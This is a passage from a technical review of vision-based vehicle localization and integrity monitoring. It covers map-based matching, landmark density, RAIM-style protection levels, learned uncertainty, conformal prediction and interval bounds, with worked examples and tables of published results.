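Other methods thin out photographs instead of points. In *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*, Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026) group the map's photographs by place and keep at least two of each place, choosing those that look least alike. This would tend to preserve a night photograph if the survey included one.

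### Street maps and satellite images

Street maps and satellite images already cover most roads, so a car that could localize with them would need no special survey. *DiffVL* (2025) describes localizing with street maps as difficult because map symbols look nothing like the street in a camera image.

OrienterNet, the system built by Sarlin and colleagues, bridges this gap with two neural networks. One turns the camera image into a view from above, estimating how far away each part of the scene is. The other turns the street map, with its building outlines, pavements and trees, into a grid of the same kind. The software then lays the first grid over the second in every position and heading within the search area and converts the scores into probabilities:

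$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{M(\xi)+\Omega(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{M(\xi')+\Omega(\xi')}}$$

For a pose $\xi$, $M$ measures how well the two grids agree. $\Omega$ expresses how likely anyone is to take a picture there, so it is low in the middle of a river. On a street with repeated buildings, $P$ has several peaks, so the position is ambiguous. Combining successive images can remove the false peaks, and in one example this brought the error below 30 centimetres.

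These probabilities are useful, but they don't directly give the integrity risk. They add up to one over the search area, even if the car is outside it. Combining images also means multiplying their probabilities as if their errors were independent. An outdated building outline biases the estimate from every image in the same way, so multiplying makes the wrong position look increasingly certain.

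Accuracy is still improving. *HOLO* (2026) reports a 16% gain over the previous best method in localizing images to within one and two metres on nuScenes, a standard driving dataset. *Cross-View Sequential Visual Localization with Spatio-Temporal Context Modeling for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a system that compares six successive camera images with a satellite image about 79 metres across. The system first selects one of 361 grid cells, each about 4 metres wide, then estimates the position within that cell. It was tested on real roads without being retrained for them.

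| Scene | Mean error | Within 1 m | Within 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal road | 1.38 m | 43.2% | 100% |
| Urban main road | 1.78 m | 16.7% | 99.9% |
| Dusk | 2.86 m | 9.1% | 96.5% |
| Intersection | 3.02 m | 14.5% | 93.8% |
| Elevated road | 3.67 m | 0.2% | 94.8% |
| All scenes | 2.84 m | 10.7% | 96.9% |

The mean error of 2.84 metres is almost ten times the local-street limit of 0.29 metres. It is also too large to identify the lane on a freeway, which requires a sideways error of no more than 1.57 metres. This comparison is a little harsh because the measured error includes forward error, and being 2 metres off in that direction hardly matters on a freeway. But about 3% of positions were off by more than 5 metres, and a driverless car is allowed only one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours.

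Wang and colleagues explain that the system performed poorly on elevated roads because these roads look alike and have few distinctive objects beside them. Dusk made little difference, but the nine kinds of scene did not include night. On a test dataset, the two-step search's first choice of cell was correct in 69% of cases, and the second step is not designed to correct a wrong choice. Choosing the neighbouring cell can put the car's estimated position in the next lane.

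The satellite image was centred on a reading from an ordinary GPS receiver, accurate to within metres, so the camera may have added little accuracy on some roads. It could still help where buildings disturb the GPS signal. Even a perfect match would leave the satellite image's own error. *Driver2Map* uses hand-picked reference points to line up a street map and a satellite image with a lane map, and then has to correct the remaining offset.

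### When the road has changed

A moved sign is more dangerous than a missing one, which leaves the car with one landmark fewer. If a crew puts a sign back one metre further along the road and the car has no other landmark for its forward position, the computed position is also wrong by one metre. The residual stays small despite this error because the car has no other landmark to check the sign against.

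Frequent surveys shorten the time such errors remain in the map. Mobileye automatically compares each uploaded description with its map and updates the map where they differ. Qin and colleagues show new lane lines gradually replacing old ones as more cars pass. But their voting scheme can be slow to update well-surveyed roads. If 100 observations have marked a cell as lane line, it takes more than 100 observations of bare road to relabel it, unless the server discards old votes.

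A car could also check the map as it drives. In *Language-Driven Semantic Change Detection in Urban Maps via Multi-Modal Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and Mohanty compare the objects in a scene before and after a possible change. They compute one difference score from camera images and another from 3D points, then combine them using hand-chosen weights. They tested the method on simulated drives with objects such as traffic lights and signs erased. They kept the light, weather and viewpoint the same before and after, which isolates the effect of the missing objects but leaves out the main difficulty on a real road, where these conditions change.

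Failing to detect a pole at night is weak evidence that the pole has gone. Suppose 1% of mapped poles have disappeared, and the camera detects 95% of the remaining ones by day but only 50% at night. After one failed detection, the probability that the pole has gone is 17% by day and 2% at night. After three independent failures, it is 99% by day but only 7% at night. A system that removed poles from the map after a few failed night detections would mostly delete poles that are still there, so daytime drives are much better for finding changes.

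### When more landmarks reduce the risk

The main studies of landmark density and integrity risk come from Matthew Spenko and his collaborators. They worked with lidar data and simulated robots, so their numbers don't carry over directly to cameras. Their starting point is to add up the risk over all possible faults:

$$P(\text{HMI})=\sum_i P(\text{HMI}\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)$$

HMI is hazardous misleading information. $H_0$ is the case in which every measurement is sound, and each of the other cases has a particular set of faulty measurements. An additional landmark usually lowers the probability of HMI in a given case, because the sound measurements fix the position better and expose the faulty ones. But it also adds measurements that can be faulty, which changes how probable each case is.

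*Quantifying mobile robot localization safety for an EKF-based SLAM estimator* (Abdul Hafez, Joerger and Spenko, 2024) found that denser maps made a robot's localization safer until the landmarks became too close together to tell apart, after which more landmarks made it less safe. The robot paired each measurement with the nearest landmark, which can be the wrong one when landmarks are close together. Suppose the predicted position along a row of identical poles has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the poles are 3 metres apart, the robot picks the wrong one when the error exceeds 1.5 metres, which happens about six times in ten million. If they are 1 metre apart, it picks the wrong one about 10% of the time.

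A camera can distinguish some landmarks by appearance, so it should handle denser maps than a lidar that detects only shapes. Darkness reduces this advantage, since a pole with a red sign and a pole with a blue one may both appear as dark vertical lines. The best density for a camera map could therefore be lower at night than by day, even though the car needs landmarks more at night.

The nearest landmark can also be the wrong match because the detected object is not on the map. The object might be a new post, or the edge of a van parked where the map has a pole. Chen, Pervan and Spenko (2024), in *Quantifying the Risk of Unmapped Associations for Mobile Robot Localization Safety*, call this an unmapped association and were the first to estimate its probability for each landmark. Earlier studies had assumed a value, which Chen and colleagues found reasonable in many situations using data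 from downtown Chicago. They still recommend estimating the probability wherever safety requirements are strict. This is probably more important for sparse maps than for dense ones. If a street has 24 pole-like objects and the map holds four of them, most of the objects the detector finds have no correct match on the map.

The landmarks around a place determine how many such errors localization can tolerate there. *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions* (2023) defines resilience as the largest number of simultaneous faults for which the position error stays within its limit with the required probability. The calculation treats each direction separately, which suits roads where the sideways limit is tighter than the forward one. On a road with lane lines and a single pole, the resilience in the forward direction would be zero, because one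 wrong match is enough to push the car's estimated position past the limit.

If a stretch of road has too few landmarks, the operator can add some. Chen, Abdul Hafez and colleagues developed a method for finding the smallest number needed (*Landmark Augmentation for Mobile Robot Localization Safety*, 2021). They simulated a robot on a 150-metre path with landmarks every 5 metres along one side, except in a 100-metre gap, where the integrity risk rose above their threshold of 10⁻⁷. Eleven additional landmarks brought it back below the threshold everywhere, whereas ten evenly spaced ones did not. The added landmarks therefore had to be about 8 metres apart rather than 9, which is much closer than street lamps normally stand.

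Searching the whole path for the best landmark positions took seven hours, even for this simple case. A faster version follows the path until the risk exceeds the threshold, adds the landmark that lowers it most at that point, and starts again from the beginning. If one landmark is not enough, it tries two. This version took about three minutes, but it can add more landmarks than necessary.

The method assumes a precise map, a known path and normally distributed measurement noise. A shuttle on a fixed route would have a known path, and its operator could put reflective posts where the calculation shows they are needed. For a camera system, the calculation would have to include only landmarks that the camera can still detect at night. Otherwise, the computed risk would apply only to daytime driving.

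## Bounding the error from landmark geometry

A car can base its protection level on the largest error that could go undetected given the landmarks in view. Aircraft GPS receivers have long done something similar, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to find its position but usually tracks more, so it can check the measurements against one another and bound the error that an undetected fault could cause. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAIM to an aircraft camera that measures its pose from points on a runway. The same steps apply to a car with a map of landmarks.

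### Checking the landmarks against one another

RAIM needs a linear relation between pose and measurements, which the pinhole projection doesn't provide. The software therefore approximates the projection near the estimated pose by its slope, meaning the number of pixels each landmark moves per metre or degree of change in the pose. It also divides every measurement by the standard deviation of its noise, so that all of them are on the same scale. The result is

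$$z=H\,\delta+v+f$$

Here $z$ holds the differences between the measured and predicted pixel positions, two for each landmark, and $\delta$ is the small correction to the pose. The matrix $H$ contains the slopes, $v$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $f$ holds the faults, which are zero for correct matches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and one pixel of noise, a signpost 20 metres ahead has a slope of 50 per metre for sideways movement.

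Least squares gives the best correction, $\hat\delta=H^{\dagger}z$, with $H^{\dagger}=(H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}$. Whatever the correction can't explain remains as the residual:

$$r=z-H\hat\delta=(I-HH^{\dagger})(v+f)$$

A fault therefore has two parts. The part $HH^{\dagger}f$ looks exactly like a change of pose, so it becomes a position error. The rest stays in the residual and is the only part the software can detect.

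If all matches are correct, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared normal values. With $n$ landmarks there are $2n$ measurements and six unknowns, which leaves $2n-6$ degrees of freedom. For ten landmarks, the squared length averages 14 and exceeds 49 by chance about once in 100,000 images. If that false-alarm rate is acceptable, the software raises an alarm when the squared length exceeds 49. With only three landmarks, the pose fits all six measurements exactly, so the residual is zero even if a match is wrong.

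*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested this check on 1,261 runway images. A neural network located the four corners of each runway and estimated the noise in each corner's position. The resulting sums closely followed the theoretical distribution. In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When Valentin and colleagues imposed an error of that size on all the images, the sums were clearly separated from the normal ones. But that is a gross error, and a car must also be protected against faults that shift its estimated position by less than a metre.

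### The fault that hides best

An image can pass the test and still contain a fault. To bound the damage, the software goes through a list of fault hypotheses, each of which names a set $S$ of landmarks that might be wrong. For each set, it looks for the fault that moves the position most while adding least to the residual. The ratio between the two is the slope of that hypothesis:

$$g_S=\max_{f}\frac{|e^{\top}H^{\dagger}f|}{\lVert(I-HH^{\dagger})f\rVert}$$

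The maximum runs over all faults that affect only the landmarks in $S$, and $e$ selects a direction, such as sideways. The maximum has a closed-form solution, so the software doesn't need to try individual faults. The slope is large for a landmark that nothing else can check, such as the only pole on a road that otherwise has just lane lines.

The size of the fault also matters, because a large enough fault will almost certainly fail the test. The detection boundary $\lambda$ is the residual size at which a fault still passes with the largest probability the risk budget allows. Multiplying it by the worst slope gives the largest position error that an undetected fault has to be credited with. Ordinary noise adds to this error, so the protection level is

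$$PL=\lambda\,\max_S g_S+k\,\sigma_x$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the position error from noise alone and $k$ is the number of standard deviations that the required probability demands. The software computes this separately for each direction.

The boundary has to lie well above the test's threshold. Suppose four landmarks each provide one measurement of the same distance, and each is wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The total allowed risk is 10⁻⁸, with half allotted to faults, and the test may raise one false alarm in 100,000 images. The threshold for the length of the residual is then 5.1. A fault that adds 5.1 to the residual would pass about four times in ten, because noise often cancels part of it. One of the four landmarks is wrong in about 4 images out of 10,000, so to keep the risk from faults within 5 × 10⁻⁹, the test may miss only one fault in 80,000. That requires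 a boundary of about 9.2.

### How the bound depends on the number of landmarks

The arithmetic is simplest when $n$ equally good landmarks each measure the car's position along the road, with noise $\sigma$. The best estimate is their average, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If one landmark is wrong by $f$, the average shifts by $f/n$ and the residual grows by $(f/\sigma)\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. Dividing the shift by the residual gives a slope of $\sigma/\sqrt{n(n-1)}$. With a round value of 9 for the detection boundary, and 5.73 standard deviations for a risk of 10⁻⁸, the protection level is

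$$PL=\frac{9\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n-1)}}+\frac{5.73\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

| Landmarks | Fault term, σ = 0.10 m | Noise term, σ = 0.10 m | Protection level, σ = 0.10 m | Protection level, σ = 0.20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 m | 0.29 m | 0.55 m | 1.09 m |
| 8 | 0.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.32 m | 0.65 m |
| 16 | 0.06 m | 0.14 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 32 | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.26 m |

A car that detects 16 landmarks by day has an error bound of 0.20 metres, within the 0.29 metres that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets. If darkness hides half of the landmarks and doubles the noise of the rest, the bound rises to 0.65 metres and the car may no longer use its position. Losing the eight landmarks without any added noise would raise the bound to 0.32 metres, which also exceeds the limit. To stay within the limit, the car needs 10 landmarks at the daytime noise level and 27 at twice that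 level. With a single landmark the fault term is infinite, because there is no other measurement to check it against.

The round values slightly understate the error bound. With the fault and false-alarm rates above, the boundary grows from about 9 for four landmarks to about 11 for sixteen, which would raise the bound for sixteen from 0.20 to 0.21 metres. Giving half the risk budget to faults leaves less for noise and raises 5.73 to 5.85.

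A bigger complication is that the requirement of 10⁻⁸ applies to an hour of driving, whereas the car computes a bound for every image. If the car took ten images a second and their errors were independent, the risk allowed per image would be only 3 × 10⁻¹³. The multiplier would then rise from 5.73 to 7.3, and the noise term for sixteen landmarks from 0.14 to 0.18 metres. Successive images share much of their error, so the right multiplier probably lies between 5.73 and 7.3.

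### A simulated runway

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues computed the full six-dimensional bound for a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with the camera one kilometre before the runway and 150 metres up. They calculated the positions of the runway points and added one pixel of random noise, rather than using real images. The permitted risk was 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the figure for a driverless car.

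With only the four corners, the bound on the forward position was over 400 metres. Adding points along the edges reduced it to about 32 metres with 20 points and below 26 metres with 30. The first few extra points help most, because four points leave only two degrees of freedom for detecting faults. As the number of points $n$ grows large, the noise term shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ and the fault term in proportion to $n^{-3/4}$, so the noise term eventually becomes the larger of the two. Both terms are proportional to the pixel noise.

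The 400-metre figure should not be applied to cars, because an aircraft sees a distant, flat runway head-on, and moving forwards changes the image in almost the same way as tilting the nose. A car passes landmarks 10 or 20 metres away, some of them well to the side, and these fix its forward position far better. More landmarks and less noise should have the same effect for cars, provided the landmarks are spread across the view.

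Knowing the camera's orientation also makes the bounds much tighter. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the forward bound fell from over 700 metres to below 140 when the camera no longer had to estimate its orientation, and the sideways bound fell to about 2.5 metres. A car could take part of its orientation from inertial sensors or lane lines, but the bound then has to include the errors in those measurements.

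### Tests on recorded drives and flights

*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) tested a similar bound on five recorded flights of a small drone with a stereo camera. A laser tracker recorded the drone's true position as it flew through a machine hall. Because more than 10% of visual measurements are often wrong, the software first removed the worst-fitting features one at a time until the rest passed the chi-squared test. It then assumed that at most one wrong feature remained.

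In *Safety-quantifiable Line Feature-based Monocular Visual Localization with 3D Prior Map*, Zheng, Wen and Hsu (2022) matched straight lines in the camera image to lines from a 3D point cloud and allowed for several remaining faults. They tested the method on drone flights and on a ground vehicle that drove 295.5 metres around a university square in Hong Kong. Both teams compared their protection level with the usual bound of three standard deviations, which ignores faults. Coverage in the table is the share of images for which the bound was at least as large as the true error.

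| Test | Assumed noise | Coverage of protection level | Coverage of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Waslander, four flights, one direction | 1 pixel | about 95% | 35–54% |
| Li and Waslander, fifth flight, one direction | 1 pixel | about 85% | 22% |
| Zheng and colleagues, drone, position | 7 pixels | 74–77% | 20–25% |
| Zheng and colleagues, drone, heading | 7 pixels | 19% | 2% |
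| Zheng and colleagues, ground vehicle, position | 13.1 pixels | 88–94% | 7–40% |
| Zheng and colleagues, ground vehicle, heading | 13.1 pixels | 8% | 0.5% |

Allowing for faults clearly makes the bound more reliable, but even in the best row with one pixel of assumed noise, the bound fails in about one image in twenty. Neither paper aimed for 10⁻⁸. Both used three standard deviations for the noise term, which should cover 99.7% of errors if noise is the only problem, but their bounds covered less than that.

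One reason may be that both teams set the detection boundary equal to the test's threshold. A somewhat larger fault can still pass when noise cancels part of it, and their bounds don't allow for this. The assumed noise was also too small in places. When Li and Waslander raised it to 1.5 or 2 pixels, coverage rose to nearly 100% on four flights and about 95% on the fifth. They suspected errors in the fifth flight's map. The position errors support this, since the typical error was 3.2 centimetres against the laser tracker but only 1.1 centimetres against a map that the same software had built.

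The ground vehicle's result is weaker than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues chose the noise level on the same drive they used to test it. With the 7 pixels they had used for the drone, coverage was between 55% and 85%, depending on the direction. They then increased the noise until coverage levelled off, at 13.1 pixels, and reported that result. A second drive would have shown whether this value was right for the camera or only for that recording. The typical position error was 1.6 metres, more than five times the local-street limit, so even with a perfect bound, the position would have been unusable for keeping to a lane on such a street.

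Heading was the worst case by far. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the many horizontal lines in the scene, which constrain heading poorly, and partly to inertial drift. The drift enters through the starting estimate but is missing from the error model, so the protection level does not cover it.

The method did respond correctly to poor geometry. *Accurate and Safety-quantifiable Localization Methods for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Zheng, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers the same flights, reports that the bound rose sharply when most lines in view were parallel and left one direction almost unconstrained. During severe motion blur, however, the error grew beyond the bound because the software assumed that pixel noise had not changed.

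### Fault rates and simultaneous faults

Camera landmarks have no failure records comparable to those used to estimate how often satellites fail, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each point fails independently with a probability of 10⁻⁴. This figure has little effect on the bound for a single fault. In the example with four landmarks, a fault rate a hundred times higher raises the detection boundary only from 9.2 to 10.1, which adds about 3 centimetres to the bound.

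The fault rate has a much larger effect on how many landmarks can be wrong at once. At 10⁻⁴ faults per landmark, two or more of sixteen landmarks are wrong in about one image in 830,000. That is already more than a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ budget, so a bound that covers only single faults isn't enough. If 1% of the matches that survive RANSAC are wrong, that share rises to 1.1% of images.

The one-dimensional formula extends to $s$ simultaneous faults. The worst case is that all $s$ landmarks are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, which gives

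$$PL_s=9\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{s}{n(n-s)}}+\frac{5.73\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

With sixteen landmarks, 0.10 metres of noise and the boundary still at 9, the bound is 0.23 metres for two faults, 0.27 for four and 0.37 for eight. The car could therefore tolerate four faults on a local street but not five.

Covering more faults also takes more computing. With up to four faults, 16 landmarks give 2,516 hypotheses, while 200 landmarks give 66 million, too many to check individually in every image. A sparse map leaves fewer hypotheses to check, but it also has fewer good landmarks for detecting the bad ones. The software needs at least three correct landmarks to compute a full pose without the faulty ones, so it can't cover two faults when only four landmarks are in view.

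*Robust GPS-Vision Localization via Integrity-Driven Landmark Attention* (2021) warns that several camera and GPS measurements can fail together in cities, and that excluding them can worsen the geometry. In the example, removing four suspect landmarks out of eight raises the bound from 0.32 to 0.55 metres. This can still be the right choice if the four are wrong, but a complete risk calculation has to include the possibility that they were removed by mistake.

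Wrong matches are also usually not independent. If the software confuses two poles, it gives each the other's map position, so both measurements are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe matching errors as permutations of the landmarks, rather than as separate errors added to each measurement. On a façade of identical windows, nearly all matches can be wrong together, but multiplying their individual failure probabilities would put the chance of this near zero.

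### Wrong noise and a curved projection

If the assumed noise is too small, the bound shrinks and the software cannot directly detect the mistake. Suppose sixteen landmarks have a real noise of 0.20 metres, but the software assumes 0.10. The bound stays at 0.20 metres, which is now only four standard deviations of the position error. Noise alone would push the error past the bound about once in 18,000 images. The chi-squared test would reject about 63% of these images because the residuals are larger than expected, but the other 37% would pass with a bound that is far too small.

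Valentin and colleagues used a network that estimates the noise separately for each point and image instead of assuming a fixed value. The network slightly underestimated the noise even on images like those in its training data, so they suggest enlarging each standard deviation by about 20%. They added the residual test because, on unfamiliar images, the network may assign small standard deviations to points with large errors.

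The linear approximation causes less trouble, as long as the starting pose is good. For a pole 10 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, a forward error of 0.29 metres makes the approximation wrong by about 0.35 pixels, which is less than typical noise. With an error of 3 metres, it is wrong by 51 pixels. A bound of a few centimetres is therefore more trustworthy than one of many metres, although a bound of many metres would make the car stop using the position anyway. The serious danger is a solver that has settled on a false pose, because the software then calculates the slopes at that pose and the bound describes errors around the wrong position.

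### Errors that all landmarks share

The formula for $s$ faults grows without limit as $s$ approaches $n$. If all landmarks are wrong by the same amount, there is no correct one to reveal the error. In the one-dimensional example, a shared bias $b$ shifts every measurement and their average by $b$ but leaves the differences between measurements unchanged.

The same happens with a full pose if the biases have the pattern that a real change of pose $d$ would produce. The fault is then $f=Hd$, and

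$$(I-HH^{\dagger})\,Hd=Hd-Hd=0$$

The estimated pose is wrong by $d$, but the residual contains only noise. Valentin and colleagues likewise conclude that their runway monitor gets worse at detecting faults as pixel errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect them when the errors are perfectly correlated.

Changed light can produce such a pattern. Suppose a low sun lights only the left side of every pole in a street, and the detector places the centre of each pole 5 centimetres too far to the left. The pole measurements are then all consistent with a car position 5 centimetres too far to the right. Overexposure or blur that moves all corners in the same direction closely resembles a turn of the camera. Real biases rarely match a change of pose exactly, so they usually leave some residual, but it can be too small to distinguish from the noise.

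Adding landmarks makes this problem worse in one respect, because it shrinks the bound without reducing the bias they share. With 32 landmarks and 0.10 metres of noise, the bound is 0.13 metres. If all 32 share a bias of 0.15 metres, the true error exceeds the bound in almost nine images out of ten, and the test raises no more alarms than it would without the bias.

Partial correlation is enough to spoil the noise term. If the errors of any two landmarks have a correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

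$$\sigma_x=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho}$$

For sixteen landmarks, 0.10 metres of noise and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.05 metres instead of 0.025. The noise term doubles to 0.29 metres, which uses up the whole local-street limit. Even an unlimited number of landmarks would only reduce it to 0.26 metres. The $n^{-1/2}$ rule that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues derived requires independent errors across landmarks, which can't be relied on when the landmarks are lit by the same sun and photographed through the same lens.

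Engineers can measure the correlation and include it in $\Sigma_n$, the covariance matrix of the pixel noise, or enlarge the matrix to allow for it. They can also test the image for overexposure and blur before using its features, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Solution separation, which compares the camera's position estimate with one from other sensors, can reveal a bias that all the landmarks share.

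Any remaining shared bias must be added to the protection level in full. With sixteen landmarks and a bound of 0.20 metres, the local-street limit leaves 9 centimetres for this bias, or 4.5 pixels for landmarks 20 metres away. Whether that is enough depends on how far changes in light move the detected features. Zhu and colleagues knew of an error model based on local brightness for checkerboard-like corners, but knew of none for other types of feature.

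## Bounding the error with learned models and calibration data

RAIM can bound the error because the slopes in its matrix $H$ link each landmark's pixel error to the position. A neural network that turns a whole image into a position has no such formula. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) points out that the network's error depends on the shapes of the buildings, the features in view and the light. Engineers could compute the network's slopes numerically, but a tiny change to an image sometimes changes the output a lot, so the slopes would be a poor guide to larger changes. Engineers therefore estimate the error from recorded data, or set limits on the inputs and work out the worst error those limits allow.

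### Noisy inputs and gaps in training

Part of the uncertainty comes from the input. A dark image may not contain enough detail to fix the position, and a row of identical windows fits several positions. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A network can learn to estimate it by outputting a standard deviation $\sigma$ along with each position. During training it then receives the penalty

$$L=\log\sigma+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

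where $e$ is the true error, known for the training images. If the error is 0.5 metres, the penalty is lowest at $\sigma$ = 0.5. A smaller value makes the second term grow, and a larger one makes the first term grow.

The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. If a network was trained only on images of sunny streets, its predictions may be wrong in snow, and its $\sigma$ may be wrong too, because it learned both from the same images. Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* that networks that output a pose directly are unreliable outside their training conditions.

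### Asking the network from 24 positions

Gupta and Gao estimate both kinds of uncertainty for a car that has a lidar map and one camera. Their software starts from a position estimate, which can come from any localization system, and renders the map as a depth image seen from that position. One network compares the depth image with the camera image and predicts how far the position estimate is from the truth. A second network estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

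The software checks whether the first network can be trusted by repeating the comparison from 24 random positions within 1 metre of the estimate in each direction. If one of these positions lies 0.40 metres to the right of the estimate, and the network puts it 0.65 metres to the right of the car's true position, the estimate comes out 0.25 metres too far right. All 24 comparisons give roughly the same figure if the network works well here, and widely varying figures if it does not.

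The software gives less weight to outliers. It measures how far each answer lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation, and an answer ten units away gets about a thousandth of the median answer's weight. It then adds up 24 bell curves, a Gaussian mixture:

$$p(\rho)=\sum_{i=1}^{24}w_i\,\mathcal{N}\big(\rho;\,e_i,\,\sigma_i^2\big)$$

Here $p(\rho)$ is the probability density of a position error $\rho$, $e_i$ is the error according to comparison $i$, $\sigma_i$ is its uncertainty and $w_i$ is its weight. For an integrity risk of 1%, the software finds the two points that cut off 0.5% of the probability at each end and uses the one further from zero as the protection level.

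Gupta and Gao trained the networks on six KITTI drives and tested them on 4,441 images from a seventh. The margin in the table is the average difference between the bound and the true error, counting only images where the bound held and stayed within the alert limit.

| Direction | Margin | Failure rate | Failure rate without the 24 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.49 m | 1% | 5% |
| Forwards | 0.77 m | 1% | 5% |
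| Height | 0.38 m | under 1% | 2% |

The extra positions help, since the network's own $\sigma$ was overconfident. But at ten images a second, a failure rate of 1% means one failure every ten seconds on average. In many of those cases, the bound exceeded the alert limit, so the car would not have used the position. The sideways margin alone is larger than the 0.29 metres allowed on local streets. When Gupta and Gao set the target risk below 1%, either the failure rate did not fall to match or the bounds and false alarms grew considerably.

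The test was also fairly easy. The position estimates were randomly offset from the truth by up to 2 metres, whereas a real localization system's errors would cluster where the scene is difficult. The map came from the same drive as the images. All 24 comparisons use the same camera image, so glare could cause the same error in each one and make the results consistent with a wrong position.

*Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests learned uncertainty at night and in snow as well as in sun, but the strictest bound it checks is meant to hold 99.7% of the time.

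### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, sets the bound from errors measured on held-out data. Suppose engineers drive a mapped route with an accurate reference system and record the position errors for 199 images not used in training. They take the 180th smallest error, say 0.40 metres. The error on a new image will then be at most 0.40 metres with a probability of at least 90%.

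The reasoning uses only ranks. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the sorted list, and 180 of those places are within the bound. With $n$ calibration samples and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counted from the smallest, and

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{error within bound})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

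where the upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. Nothing here requires normally distributed errors or a good network. A bad network simply gets a large bound.

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied this to pose. A network looks for known points on an object, which play the part of landmarks, and outputs for each point $k$ a most likely pixel $q_k$ and its probability $p_k$. The score of a calibration image with true pixel positions $y_k$ is

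$$s=\max_k\;p_k\,\lVert y_k-q_k\rVert$$

so it is highest when the network is confident and wrong. If $\tau$ is the calibrated threshold for this score, each point in a new image gets a circle of radius $\tau/p_k$. With $\tau$ = 0.5, a point with a probability of 0.1 gets a circle of 5 pixels, and one with 0.02 gets 25 pixels. The software then finds all poses that put every point inside its circle. Because the score uses the worst point in each image, the 90% applies to all circles at once and therefore to the pose as well.

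Yang and Pavone calibrated their method on 200 images of objects on a table and tested it on 1,214 images, including those 200. For all eight objects, the set of poses contained the true pose about 90% of the time. The error bounds were tight for most images, but were sometimes useless because they allowed a rotation error of 180 degrees. Computing the bounds took about eight seconds per image.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. According to the theory, the actual figure for any one set of 200 images is usually between 86% and 94%.

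Coverage is also an average over images, so the failures can cluster. In *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, Pathak and Seifi (2026) predicted the pose of head-worn cameras in kitchens. A single threshold covered about 90% of all frames but about 60% of the hardest quarter. The lower figure follows largely from how they chose that quarter. They ranked frames by the size of the error, so all the failures fall in the hardest quarter, and 10% of all frames is 40% of a quarter of them.

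Their remedy is to divide each error by a predicted difficulty before calibrating, so that hard frames get wider bounds. In one test, this raised coverage of the hardest quarter of frames from 75% to 93%, while overall coverage stayed at about 94%. The number of failures therefore hardly changed, but most of them now occurred on frames with smaller errors. This helps a car because a small error is less likely to exceed the alert limit.

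### Carrying worst-case ranges through the calculation

In interval methods, engineers state the largest error each measurement can have, and the software computes every position consistent with those limits, without using probabilities. For a pole 4 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead, if the sideways distance is certain to within 5 centimetres and the angle to within 0.1 degrees, the forward distance must lie between 9.83 and 10.18 metres. If a second pole limits the same distance to between 9.95 and 10.30 metres, the distance must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 9.95 and 10.18 metres.

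The result is guaranteed as long as the limits on the inputs hold, but a wrong match violates them. Sometimes the ranges then no longer overlap, which reveals the fault. More dangerously, they can still overlap in a smaller region that excludes the true position. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes both outcomes for a robot that wrongly detects a return to a place it visited before.

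Worst-case error limits also grow quickly. When Zeng and colleagues chain two movements, they add the limits on the rotation errors. A hundred steps with at most 0.01 degrees of error each give a limit of 1 degree, whereas independent random errors of that size would typically add up to 0.1 degrees. Matching against a map avoids this accumulation. Ehambram (2023) writes in *Localization in Urban Environments* that probabilistic methods tend to underestimate the error, while interval methods tend to overestimate it so much that the system is of no practical use. His system combines the two, using intervals to bound the possible poses and probabilities to find the most likely ones within those bounds. It needs lidar and GNSS as well as a stereo camera.

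Camera-based localization can also use a model of the image itself. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes a set containing every image of a known target that a range of camera poses could produce, then uses the actual image to narrow that range. On a street, such a model would presumably have to include shadows and glare.

Setting the limits is harder, because no physical law caps the error of a feature detector. Zeng and colleagues use conformal prediction to set them, so the final guarantee is again statistical. This guarantee also weakens as measurements are added, unless the calibration covers them jointly. If each of 30 points stays within its range 99% of the time, the chance that all of them do so at once could be as low as 70%.

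### Predicting which matches are wrong

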